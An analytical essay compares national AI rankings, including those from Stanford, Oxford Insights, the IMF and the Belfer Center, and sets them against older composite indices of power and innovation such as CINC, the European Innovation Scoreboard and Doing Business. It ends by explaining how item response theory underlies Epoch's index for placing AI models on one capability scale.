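The *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025), written for Harvard University's Belfer Center, compares the technological power of 25 countries. AI is one of its five technologies and counts for a quarter of the total score. The AI score combines eight pillars and relies mostly on national totals. For example, it measures human capital by the number of high-impact publications, without adjusting for population.

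The table compares the five. Stanford's rankings come from Daily Excelsior's *India ranks 3rd in Stanford University Global AI Vibrancy tool* (2025). The IMF's rankings come from Haag's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (2025), a US Federal Reserve note that compares nine countries and leaves out Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

| | Stanford 2025 | Global AI Index 2025 | Oxford Insights 2025 | IMF 2023 | Belfer Center 2025, all five technologies |
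|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | 36 | 93 | 195 | 174 | 25 |
| Indicators | 23 | 108 | 69 | 29 | 8 pillars for AI |
| Mostly counts | totals | totals and rates | policies and institutions | rates and ratings | totals |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 8 | 30 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Singapore | below 5 | 3 | 7 | no entry | 16 |
| India | 3 | 17 | 27 | 71 | 9 |
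| United Arab Emirates | below 5 | 10 | 19 | no entry | 19 |

The Belfer column covers all five technologies because Rosenbach and colleagues state the order of countries only for the five combined. On AI alone, they put the United States first, with China and Europe roughly level behind it.

Six countries make 15 pairs. Leaving out the IMF column, which has gaps, eight of these pairs have the same order everywhere: the United States is ahead of the other five, China is ahead of India and the Emirates, and Britain is ahead of the Emirates. Six pairs change order from one index to another. (The last pair, Singapore and the Emirates, has no order in Stanford's column.)

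### Why China is second, eighth and thirtieth

China's 30th place on the IMF index has little to do with AI. The indicators include fixed telephone lines per 100 people, tariffs, the free movement of capital and how much say citizens have in government. China could double its output of AI models without changing any of these. The ranking also exaggerates the gap between the two countries, since the United States ranks 27 places above China but scores 0.77 out of 1 to China's 0.64.

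Oxford Insights' pillar scores show more precisely where China loses ground.

| Pillar | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| AI infrastructure | 91.8 | 78.4 |
| Governance | 82.5 | 91.1 |
| Public-sector adoption | 92.9 | 49.0 |
| Development and diffusion | 88.2 | 74.7 |
| Resilience | 78.3 | 77.3 |

China ranks second in the world on AI infrastructure and on development and diffusion, the two pillars closest to what the Stanford and Tortoise indices measure. More than 90 countries, including Bhutan and Uganda, score higher than China on public-sector adoption. A plain average of the six pillars would put China 12th, so Oxford Insights must be giving more weight to the pillars where China is strong. If China scored 74.7 on public-sector adoption, the same as on its next-lowest pillar, the plain average would put it third, behind the United States and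 France.

Missing data may explain part of that low score. Iida and colleagues write that outsiders have limited access to data on how China deploys AI, and that the index "likely understates" the country's capabilities. Such gaps would lower China's score most on the public-sector adoption pillar, though nobody outside China can say by how many points.

China leads on governance, so neither country leads on every pillar. The overall American lead is still robust. Starting from equal weights, governance would need more than 62% of the total weight before China overtook the United States.

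The indices that place China second also have measurement problems. Rosenbach and colleagues find that China and Europe have similar computing power, but they measure it with the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which they acknowledge is a substitute for data on AI computing. Haag reports that China stopped submitting machines to the list around 2023. In a sample of AI supercomputers that Haag cites, covering an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, the United States has 74% of the computing power, China 14% and the European Union 4.8%. On that evidence, China has about three times the EU's AI computing power.

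Estimates of Chinese state funding are just as uncertain. Rosenbach and colleagues add $2.16 billion of government-guided funds to China's 2023 venture capital. Haag cites research finding that local government funds put about $184 billion into AI-related firms over a decade, or roughly $18 billion a year, though some of that probably went to firms with only a loose connection to AI. Adding the smaller annual amount to China's total in Stanford HAI's 2023 private investment figures would give the United States a lead of nearly seven to one, while adding the larger would reduce it to under three to one. The choice of estimate matters because funding is one of the two most heavily weighted pillars in the Belfer index. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *US still ahead of China in tech race* notes that trackers based on research output omit this American advantage.

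China can even rank first when an index measures something other than AI capability. Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026), an opinion piece in the telecoms trade press, ranks countries on how strong an AI economy they are building, including the use of AI in factories, ports and power systems. China came first with 96.0 points, South Korea second and Singapore fourth, and the United States was outside the top eight. The index is much less substantial than the five in the table, but this is a reasonable basis for comparison.

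### Why India and Singapore change places

India ranks above Singapore on the Stanford and Belfer indices, which mostly count totals, and below it on the Global AI Index and Oxford Insights' index. India has more than 200 times Singapore's population, which helps it on totals but not on rates or ratings. On the IMF index, where most of the infrastructure indicators are per person, India ranks 71st.

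The Emirates are harder to rank because much of what they have is difficult to measure. They came fifth in Stanford's 2024 edition, according to TechRepublic's *Stanford Report*, but 19th of 25 on the Belfer index across all five technologies. Rosenbach and colleagues note that Abu Dhabi attracts little recorded venture capital for AI but controls substantial computing power through the company G42. Oxford Insights ranks the Emirates 19th overall. It places them second in the world on public-sector adoption and fifth on AI infrastructure, but gives them 43 on resilience, against Kenya's 71.

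### When the method changes and the ranks follow

The two latest editions of Stanford's index both rank countries for 2023, so comparing them can show the effect of a change in method alone. TechRepublic reports the ranking from the 2024 edition, and Daily Excelsior reports places for 2023 and 2024 from the 2025 edition.

| Country | 2023, by the 2024 edition | 2023, by the 2025 edition | 2024, by the 2025 edition |
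|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3rd | 6th | 5th |
| India | 4th | 7th | 3rd |

The new method ranks Britain and India three places lower for the earlier year than the old one did, most likely because it uses fewer indicators, as discussed for India in the last section. Britain fell from third to fifth between editions, but rose from sixth to fifth when the new method is used for both years. The second comparison is the better guide to what happened in Britain because the formula stays the same.

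Oxford Insights changed its index even more. The Tashkent Times reports that the 2024 edition had 40 indicators in three pillars and the 2025 edition had 69 in six, and the central question changed as well. Between the two editions, China rose from 23rd to 8th and India from 46th to 27th, while Canada fell from 6th to 12th. Iida and colleagues say that China's rise reflects growing evidence of its capabilities. That may be partly true, but they would have to rerun the 2024 ranking with the new indicators to separate this from the effect of the new method.

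### How publishers state uncertainty

Most publishers state their doubts in words. The IMF describes its index as indicative and advises against using it for ranking, because several indicators rest on people's perceptions. Its staff got equivalent results when they recalculated the index with principal component analysis, which supports the weights but doesn't show that the survey answers are reliable. Rosenbach and colleagues call the weights on their five technologies provisional and let users change them.

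Ranks alone don't show how close countries' scores are, and they can make small gaps look large. In Stanford's 2024 edition, Germany was eighth with 18.49 points and Japan ninth with 18.47. Canada was 14th with 15.71 and Italy 22nd with 14.11, a difference of eight places but only 1.6 points.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) does better by publishing a range of ranks for every country. It uses 38 indicators to assess how well 135 countries govern AI from a human rights perspective. AI policy has 60% of the weight, enabling conditions such as the rule of law 30%, and engagement by civil society 10%.

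To test the ranking, they recalculated it in 47 ways. Seven methods of rescaling, three sets of weights and two kinds of average make 42 versions, and the other five use only the countries' order. The published ranges come from the 15 versions closest to the index's own method, which combine five linear rescalings with three sets of weights and use ordinary averages. A linear rescaling keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between countries. For each country, they dropped the highest and lowest of the 15 ranks and reported the range of the other 13.

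| Country | Published rank | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 7 | 6–11 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| Singapore | 40 | 38–51 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| India | 46 | 37–55 |
| United Arab Emirates | 55 | 55–69 |

Across the linear models, which differ only in rescaling and weights, 32.6% of countries shift by five places or fewer and 65.2% by ten or fewer. The other 47 countries shift by more than ten. The top and bottom of the list are steadier, and Norway ranks first in every linear model.

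China has the widest range of ranks of all 135 countries, and its published rank is close to the best end, probably because civil society engagement counts for 10% of the published index but a third under equal weights. The United Arab Emirates' published rank is the best in its range. The United States' range overlaps with neither Britain's nor China's, so its position relative to each looks secure.

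Overlapping ranges are harder to interpret, because one country can still rank ahead of the other in every version. If X ranks 5th and Y 6th in one version, and X ranks 8th and Y 9th in another, their ranges (5–8 and 6–9) overlap even though X is ahead both times. To tell whether Singapore's lead over India is robust, we would need to know in how many versions Singapore ranked higher.

The ranges also leave out the versions that use geometric means, which Adeleke and colleagues found moved countries furthest because many countries score zero on some indicators. They excluded these versions from the 15 to stay consistent with the index's own method, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. That is defensible, but it makes the ranges useful only to readers who already accept the method. Single indicators matter less. Dropping the most influential one, the share of electricity from low-carbon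 sources, moves countries by a total of 34 places across the whole list.

Ranges of this kind do not account for publishers' mistakes. Oxford Insights published its 2025 index in December and replaced it in January, saying the first version contained incorrect scores and rankings. South Korea moved from 8th to 5th, China moved from 6th to 8th, and France and Britain swapped second and third place.

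### What agreement between indices can show

Four of the five indices put the United States first and three put China second. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the indices didn't share so much of their data. The Stanford and Belfer indices both use the Top500, so when China stopped reporting its supercomputers, both understated its computing power. The IMF takes data from the World Bank's governance indicators and the UN's survey of online government. UCLA's *Data Critique* lists both among the sources of an earlier edition of the Oxford Insights index. If either source underrates a government, the error affects both indices.

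Publishers also cite one another. The Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index 2025* (2025), a set of country reports, cites Stanford's AI Index to support its account of France's academic talent, so the two are not independent evidence on that point.

Haag's table can be used to measure how closely three of the indices agree. It ranks nine countries (the G7 members, China and India), which form 36 pairs. Two unrelated rankings would put about 18 of these pairs in the same order.

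| Indices | Pairs in the same order, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Stanford 2024 and IMF | 21 |
| Stanford 2024 and Oxford Insights 2024 | 23 |
| Oxford Insights 2024 and IMF | 28 |

Stanford and the IMF rank pairs of countries in the same order only slightly more often than chance. Most of their disagreements involve China or India. They agree on 16 of the 21 pairs within the G7 but on only 5 of the 15 that include China or India. Oxford Insights and the IMF agree most often, as one would expect from indices that cover similar questions and share sources. The table does not show how much each of these two factors contributes.

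Agreement between indices is still useful for testing their formulas. When indices with different weights and rescaling methods produce the same order, that order probably does not depend on those choices. Random-weight tests on Tortoise's index also suggested this for the United States and China. Checking the underlying facts requires separate measurements. These support the American lead in capacity, since the United States is far ahead in both AI supercomputers and private investment, which are measured with different data.

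### How governments and the press quote the ranks

Haag's note is an example of careful official use of the indices. It starts with them, warns that their weighting and aggregation can obscure important differences, and then gives figures for data centres, electricity and investment.

Officials more often cite a rank as evidence of their own success. When Saudi Arabia came first in the Middle East and North Africa on Oxford Insights' index, Abdullah Al-Khodairi of the country's data and AI authority credited a "whole-of-government approach", according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services*. Kazakhstan's AI ministry likewise credited stronger institutions for the country's climb from 76th to 60th, The Diplomatic Insight's *Kazakhstan Emerges as Central Asia’s Leader in AI Readiness* reports. Both governments may have made progress, but Kazakhstan's two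 ranks come from different formulas, and its corrected rank is 58th.

Taiwan came 16th on the Global AI Index, and Chiou Chyou-huey, who heads its Industrial Development Administration, named talent, commercial activity and development as the "bottlenecks" that keep it out of the top ten. Breaking an index down by category in this way can help a government find weaknesses. Treating a top-ten place as the goal is riskier, because the easiest way to gain points may not be the most useful for AI.

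News reports tend to treat any change in rank as a change in the country. Republic World's *India Jumps to 3rd Spot in Global AI Rankings* (2025) explained India's rise from seventh to third partly by a 16.8% increase in AI hiring, but that increase was in 2023, the year for which India ranked seventh. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) reported the country's rank as 49th, from Oxford Insights' faulty December release. The corrected rank is 43rd, a rise of 13 places. On 2 January, Context.ph still listed Britain second and France third.

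A headline can also misstate both what an index measures and how it orders countries. *US tops world ratings for AI preparedness*, a Fox News story by Aitken, reported that the United States ranked first on the IMF index, but Haag's table puts it third. The IMF did not design the index to show who leads in AI and does not want people to use it for ranking.

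## What happened to older indices of national power and technology

The AI indices are all less than ten years old, so nobody knows yet how their rankings will look in hindsight. Researchers and governments have scored countries on power, innovation and regulation for much longer, and critics have had time to work out what went wrong with those scores.

### The Composite Index of National Capability

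Political scientists who study war often measure a country's power with the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC). It comes from the Correlates of War project, an academic programme that assembled the first version of its data in the 1960s. As Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* explains, the index has six indicators: how many people a country has, how many of them live in cities, how much iron and steel it makes, how much energy it uses, how many soldiers it has and how much it spends on its armed forces. The project divides each country's figure by the total for all countries and averages the six shares:

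CINC = (population share + urban population share + steel share + energy share + military personnel share + military expenditure share) / 6.

A country with a score of 1 would have all the world's people, steel and soldiers. Because the score is an average of shares, it also rises when other countries decline. The United States had the highest score on record in 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, the manual page for a software package that handles the data. The war had just wrecked most of the other industrial powers.

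China overtook the United States on this index in the mid-1990s, when its economy was about a tenth the size of America's at market exchange rates. In 2012 China scored about 0.22 and the United States about 0.14. Steel accounts for nearly all of that 0.08 lead. China made roughly 47% of the world's steel that year and the United States 6%, and because steel is one of six equally weighted shares, the 41-point difference adds about 0.07 to China's lead.

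Military spending was the main American strength, at about 40% of the world total against less than 10% for China. Neither country leads on all six indicators, so their order depends on the weights. Raising the weight on military spending from a sixth to about a third, and shrinking the other five in proportion, would have put the United States level with China in 2012.

Three of the six indicators count people (total population, urban population and military personnel), so half the weight goes to population size. That may have been reasonable for the wars of 1870 or 1914, when mass armies and steel decided a great deal, but it is harder to defend now that countries have satellites and precision weapons.

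The data have also contained some large errors. Version 3.01 corrected a single entry out of 72,000, Russia's military personnel in 2000, from 15.2 million to 1.004 million. This cut Russia's score for that year from 0.11 to 0.05. Another release fixed figures that sometimes put Singapore's urban population above its total population.

The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) remains in use despite criticism. The current version covers 1816 to 2022, and the Correlates of War project still describes it as widely used, while warning that the quality of the underlying figures varies greatly between countries and years.

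### Beckley's objection: gross and net resources

The best-known criticism of CINC is *The Power of Nations* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Beckley. It argues that CINC, like gross domestic product (GDP), counts a country's resources without subtracting what the country uses to sustain itself. A large population produces a lot, but it also has to be fed, governed and policed, and an army busy keeping order at home can't fight abroad. A country's power in a contest with another state depends on what is left over. The standard measures therefore exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries, above all China.

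Nobody publishes national accounts of net power, so Beckley used a stand-in, GDP multiplied by GDP per person. If Y is GDP and P is population, this equals

Y × (Y / P) = Y² / P.

If a country's population grows but its output doesn't, its CINC score rises and its score on Beckley's measure falls. Its score on Beckley's measure doubles if output and population both double, and quadruples if output doubles while population stays the same.

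On this measure the United States is far ahead of China, but the size of its lead depends on the prices used to compare GDP. China has a little over four times America's population. At market exchange rates, its GDP is a little under two thirds of America's, which gives the United States a score about ten times China's. Adjusted for China's lower prices, its GDP is about 1.3 times America's, and the American score falls to about two and a half times China's.

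Beckley tested the idea on long rivalries in which one side had more gross resources and the other more net resources, such as Britain and China in the nineteenth century and Germany and Russia before and during the First World War. China had a much larger population and a larger economy than Britain, but lost both Opium Wars. He also found that in wars and lesser disputes involving great powers over the past two centuries, the country ahead on GDP times GDP per person won more reliably than the country ahead on CINC or on GDP alone. When he reran published studies with his measure in place of the usual ones, it fitted the data better in most of them.

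This is good evidence against CINC and somewhat weaker evidence for the replacement. Many wars pit a strong state against one that is weaker by any measure, so they don't help in choosing between the two indices. No measure of resources would predict some other results, such as the American defeat in Vietnam. The squared term is also a convenience. Beckley's argument implies that costs should be subtracted, but it doesn't imply the particular weight that squaring gives income per person relative to population.

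Scholars usually compare two countries by their capability ratio, which is one country's share of the pair's combined CINC score. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* that this ratio is barely better than random guessing at predicting how military disputes end. They then used machine learning to find a new way of combining the same underlying data, and the resulting score predicted outcomes about ten times better.

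So the six indicators did contain useful information, but the plain average threw most of it away. The better score is a forecast for a particular pair of countries, not a number for each country. It therefore doesn't directly rank countries by power, and its forecasts for separate pairs may not fit into a single ranking.

The date when China overtakes the United States also varies by decades depending on the formula. In *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022) ran many scenarios for the two countries' capabilities. China surpassed the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s. Under CINC, the date is nearly fifty years earlier.

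### Comprehensive National Power

Chinese strategists rejected Western power formulas in the 1980s and built their own. *Geopolitical power calculations*, a survey of Chinese strategic writing, describes how this began. In 1984, during a study of China's defence strategy for the year 2000, scholars examined a formula by the American analyst Ray Cline:

power = (population and territory + economy + military) × (strategy + will).

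Huang Shuofeng, a colonel at the Academy of Military Science, objected that Ray Cline's formula left out science and technology and had no objective way to score strategy and will. The second objection is serious because strategy and will multiply everything else in the formula, so halving a country's scores for them halves its total score.

Huang's alternative was "comprehensive national power", which covers material resources as well as politics, culture and the quality of leadership. A team at the civilian Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a rival version in 1996. It scored 18 countries on 64 indicators in eight areas. For some indicators, the team asked 59 specialists about each government's ability to run its country.

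The civilian team's first results ranked Canada and Australia high because both have large natural resources and few people, which raised their scores on anything measured per person. The team concluded that these scores overstated the two countries' real role in the world, and revised the weights. Another reason for a revision was that natural resources had fourteen indicators and foreign trade only two. But when the makers of an index adjust its weights until the ranking looks right to them, the ranking partly reflects what they already believed.

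The survey projected both versions to 2020, using each institute's own scores and growth rates, and the results differed sharply. In the military version, China and the United States were roughly level, while in the civilian version Japan was first, the United States close behind, and China eighth.

| | Academy of Military Science | Academy of Social Sciences |
|---|---|---|
| China's rate of growth in power | about seven times the civilian estimate | slow |
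| Position in 2020 | United States and China roughly equal | Japan 1st, United States 2nd, China 8th |

The forecasts depended heavily on growth rates. The civilian team projected that American power would fall by 1% a year and Japanese power would rise by 1%. Over thirty years, those rates would bring a country that started with 55% of America's score level with it. In 2020, Japan's economy was about a quarter the size of America's at market exchange rates, and China's was about 70%. The military forecast was closer, at least on economic output.

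Neither institute published scores for years after 2010. According to interviews in Beijing that the survey cites, they worried that longer projections might feed foreign talk of a Chinese threat. Chinese leaders still use the phrase "comprehensive national power" in speeches.

### The European Innovation Scoreboard

Criticism of technology indices has been more useful, because their publishers sometimes answered it. The European Commission has published the European Innovation Scoreboard since 2001. It compares countries on research spending, skills, patents, new products and similar indicators, and combines them into a single Summary Innovation Index.

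For the first version of that index, the Commission counted the indicators on which a country was at least 20% above the European average, subtracted those on which it was at least 20% below, and rescaled the result to run from −10 to 10. This was crude, because a country 21% above average on an indicator got the same credit as one at four times the average. The 2001 edition had 18 indicators, two of which (European and American patents) counted half each, so the highest possible total before rescaling was 17. Sweden's score of 6.5 meant a net advantage of 11 indicators, and Germany's 0.6 meant a net advantage of one.

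*Indicators for National Science and Technology Policy* (Grupp and Mogee, 2004) recalculated the 2001 ranking in several ways. Among the EU countries, Sweden stayed first and Finland second under the original index, average ranks, weighted average ranks and an "Olympic" count of gold medals. Other countries moved by one to four places. The Olympic count hurt France most, because France was not first on any indicator and so ranked behind every country that was first on at least one.

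Britain did well partly because most of the 18 indicators measured inputs to innovation, on which it was strong, rather than results. When Grupp and Mogee gave inputs, intermediate steps and outputs a third of the weight each, much of Britain's advantage disappeared. Germany dropped from just above the European average to clearly below it on a scale that kept the size of the gaps between countries.

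The researchers then deliberately manipulated the index in a country's favor by leaving out indicators on which it did badly. Germany rose from seventh in the EU to third when they removed lifelong learning, venture capital and some other indicators, and Greece climbed several places. The same method barely helped Britain, because the original selection already suited it.

Each version looked reasonable. The pro-British list gave extra weight to venture capital, and the pro-German list left it out. Grupp and Mogee asked whether venture capital is a core indicator of science and technology, and one could argue it either way. They concluded that adding or removing indicators matters more than small changes of scale.

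Grupp and Schubert (2010), in *Review and new evidence on composite innovation indicators for evaluating national performance*, repeated the exercise on the 2005 edition and found "immense variability", with drastically different results possible under equal weights, weights from principal component analysis and the benefit-of-the-doubt method. They also worked out the exchange rates between indicators implied by the scoreboard's weights and found some of them strange. They advised index makers to choose weights by looking at these rates instead of relying on equal weights or any other automatic rule.

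The Commission's own technical report for the same edition, *Methodology Report on European Innovation Scoreboard 2005*, found, however, that most countries' ranks were quite stable over three years. Slovakia moved by five places, and Latvia, Poland, Romania and Iceland by two. Both findings can be true, because a fixed formula applied to slowly changing data will give much the same list every year, even if an equally defensible formula would give another list.

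In 2009, Daniele Archibugi, Mario Denni and Andrea Filippetti compared the best-known technology indices, including those of the World Economic Forum, the World Bank and the United Nations. They found that the indices broadly agreed on which countries were strong and which were weak, but differed considerably over individual countries. Some agreement was to be expected because, as with the AI indices, the publishers draw on many of the same statistics, such as research spending, patents and schooling.

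The scoreboard changed in response to such criticism. Hollanders (2023), in *A critical assessment of the European Innovation Scoreboard*, counts five major revisions up to 2021, by which time it had 32 indicators. The 2005 revision, for example, added indicators for services after critics complained of a bias towards manufacturing. Hollanders admits that the choice of indicators depends largely on practical matters, such as whether data exist for enough countries.

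The European Commission revised the method of its European Innovation Scoreboard again for 2025. It reports progress since a base year, which avoids comparing scores from different formulas. But it also groups countries by their distance from the EU average, so a country can improve and still be demoted. In 2025 Cyprus dropped from "Strong" to "Moderate" innovator although its score had risen by 17.6 points since 2018, according to the Commission's *What is the European Innovation Scoreboard (EIS)*.

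Two summaries of Finland's result in the 2026 edition show how much the choice of summary matters. ACA (2026), a Brussels association that works on international education, reported that Finland was still fourth but had fallen out of the top group. The Commission's own European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency wrote in *European Innovation Scoreboard 2026 Shows Continued Growth in Europe’s Innovation Performance* (2026) that Finland "retains its strong position".

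### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business report strongly influenced governments but ended badly. From 2003, the Bank scored how easy each country's rules made it to start and run a firm. The last edition covered 190 economies in ten equally weighted areas, such as registering a company, getting an electricity connection and paying taxes. Local lawyers, accountants and officials answered questions about a standard imaginary company, usually in the country's largest city.

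Governments treated their rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index as a target. In 2012 President Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia rise from 120th to 20th by 2018. It had reached 28th by the last edition, though few people would say it had become one of the safest places to own a business. In 2013 an independent panel under Trevor Manuel, a former South African finance minister, recommended that the Bank drop the overall ranking and keep the separate indicators, but the Bank kept both.

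Changes of method caused the first scandal over the World Bank's Doing Business index. Between 2006 and 2017 Chile's rank moved between 25th and 57th, falling under the left-wing president Michelle Bachelet and rising under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, apologised to Chile and said that much of the decline under Bachelet came from new methods rather than worse business conditions. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development recalculated the ranking with the same indicators and countries throughout, and Chile's position barely changed. They also attributed to method changes most of India's celebrated climb in those years, which included a jump from 130th to 100th in a single edition. An outside audit later found no sign that anyone had manipulated Chile's score for political reasons.

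In August 2020 the World Bank paused its Doing Business report because of irregularities in the data, and that December it published corrections for four economies, including China.

| Economy | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its report, from September 2021, described pressure on the staff from the offices of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, while the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Staff first looked for a change of method that would raise China's score. One idea was to count Hong Kong's data toward China's, which raises the problem of deciding what belongs to a country. They instead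 altered some of China's answers, which raised its score by nearly one point out of 100 and kept it at 78th, its rank the year before. Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, denied putting pressure on anyone, and the IMF's board kept her in office.

The Bank ended Doing Business the same month. Its successor, Business Ready, appeared in 2024 with scores for each topic and no overall ranking, roughly as Manuel's panel had asked eleven years earlier.

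### The case for composite indices

Despite this record, people still make composite indices. Paas and Poltimäe, two Estonian economists, give the usual reason in the case of innovation, which is that a single indicator such as research spending captures only one side of it. They consider composites the best tool available for comparing whole countries. A minister can't keep track of 32 indicators for 39 countries, and a summary at least shows where to look.

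Indices also attract attention, but they may not need a single score to do so. Grupp and Mogee recount that the early American science reports, which began in 1973, made many people in the United States see Japan as a serious industrial rival for the first time. The evidence was a rise in Japanese patents and research funding. The reports listed separate statistics, with no total. For decades, the OECD likewise resisted reducing its science and technology figures to a simple league table.

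The argument about data collection is stronger. Hollanders defends including weak survey data in the scoreboard, arguing that this draws attention to a neglected area and can persuade governments to pay for better figures. In the meantime, the weak data affect the ranking. Giving poorly measured criteria less weight, as Tortoise does, limits that effect but also gives governments less reason to improve the figures.

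How much harm a bad ranking does depends on how people use it. Grupp and Mogee, writing in 2004, knew of no national decision that had depended on publication or patent indicators. Officials mostly quoted the indicators to support what they already wanted to do. By contrast, presidents made their country's Doing Business rank a goal in itself, which gave them a reason to care about every position in the ranking. As a compromise, Grupp and Schubert would keep the composite for communication and for the competition it creates between countries, and publish the separate dimensions beside it as the basis for policy.

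### The OECD handbook's safeguards

The standard guide to building an index is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2008. It takes the builder through ten steps:

1. state a theory of what the index measures
2. select the data
3. fill in missing values
4. study how the indicators are related to one another
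5. put them on a common scale
6. choose the weights and the formula for combining them
7. test how far the ranking depends on the earlier choices
8. go back to the separate indicators to see what drives each country's score
9. compare the index with other measures
10. present the results clearly

These steps would have exposed many of CINC's problems. A routine search for extreme values would have found a figure for the Russian army equal to a tenth of the country's population. Going back to the separate indicators would have shown that China's lead rested on steel. Comparing the index with outcomes, as Carroll and Kenkel eventually did, would have shown how badly the capability ratio predicts disputes. Beckley's objection concerns the first step, defining power. The handbook requires a definition but provides no way to judge whether it is a good one.

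The scoreboard now goes through this kind of review. The European Commission's *European Innovation Scoreboard 2025* (2025) thanks the Joint Research Centre's unit for composite indicators for auditing that edition. The Centre is part of the Commission, so the audit is more a technical check than an independent one. It can show how far ranks move when weights and scales change. Tuning a ranking through the choice of indicators is much harder to detect, because each of Grupp and Mogee's tuned lists came with a respectable argument. The best protection is for the publisher to settle on the indicators before seeing the rankings. The Chinese civilian team, for one, did not set its weights in advance.

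The Bank could have remedied the Chile problem simply by recalculating the old years with each new formula and publishing both series. The altered answers on China are the only failure here that the handbook's tests could not have detected, because they all take the supplied data as given. The tests could still have made the alterations less tempting. If the Bank had published a range of ranks for each country, as the Global Index on Responsible AI now does, 78th and 85th would probably have fallen inside the same range, and nobody would have gained much by moving China from one to the other.

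## Whether AI models can be placed on one scale of capability

Many people judge the AI lead by comparing only the best model from each country instead of using a composite index. The problem of choosing weights remains, because models, like countries, are stronger in some areas than others, as Kimi K3's results on coding and hacking showed. Comparing each country's best model therefore requires some way to rank models.

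### Why a single scale is plausible

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Developers and outside evaluators run new models on dozens of them, and models that do well on one usually do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he explained this by a general factor, which he called *g*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to these correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. A model could therefore be good at many things without having a general factor.

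The correlations are high, but the benchmarks still often disagree. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that two benchmarks from different categories put about 75% of pairs of models in the same order, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks. Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations even for benchmarks on which current models differ.

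Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another that year by Ilić found one.

### Item response theory

To put a number on a general factor, analysts use *item response theory*, a family of models from educational and psychological testing. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* says the models are meant to use a person's responses to place them on a continuum that can't be observed directly, such as knowledge or stress.

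The theory gives every test taker an ability and every question a difficulty, both on the same scale. In a common version,

chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (ability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The slope a sets how quickly the chance rises as ability increases.

Analysts see only the answers, so they estimate the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit those answers best. Test takers do not all have to take the same test, as long as enough of the tests overlap.

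Suppose an invented model, Z, scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. Since σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27, Z's ability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. If the analyst sets the easy benchmark's difficulty at 130, Z's ability is 140 and the hard benchmark's difficulty is 150.

Model X takes only the easy benchmark and scores 88%, which is σ(2), so its ability is 150. Model Y takes only the hard one and scores 38%, which is σ(−0.5), so its ability is 145. X and Y have no test in common, but Z's results show how much harder the second test is, so they can be placed on the same scale, where X leads by five points.

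Equal gains in ability raise a score by different amounts. On the easy benchmark, ten more points of ability raise a score from 50% to 73%, the next ten raise it to 88%, and another ten raise it to 95%.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a version of this method in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the index uses the formula above, but replaces each question with a whole benchmark and the chance of a correct answer with the model's average score on that benchmark. It uses averages because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

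The analysis started with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the number possible if every model had taken every test. It excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A computer then adjusted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones.

The data do not determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI models, explains that Epoch rescales the results for its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model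 from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

On the original scale, Claude scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. GPT-5's score is 46% higher on that scale but only 15% higher on the published one, so a percentage gap in ECI has no meaning. Differences between scores can still be compared, as long as the S-shaped curve is correct.

The choice of benchmarks still acts as a set of weights. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in the index, much as splitting computing power into chips and data centres did in the earlier example. They also think their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which help readers who care more about one than the other.

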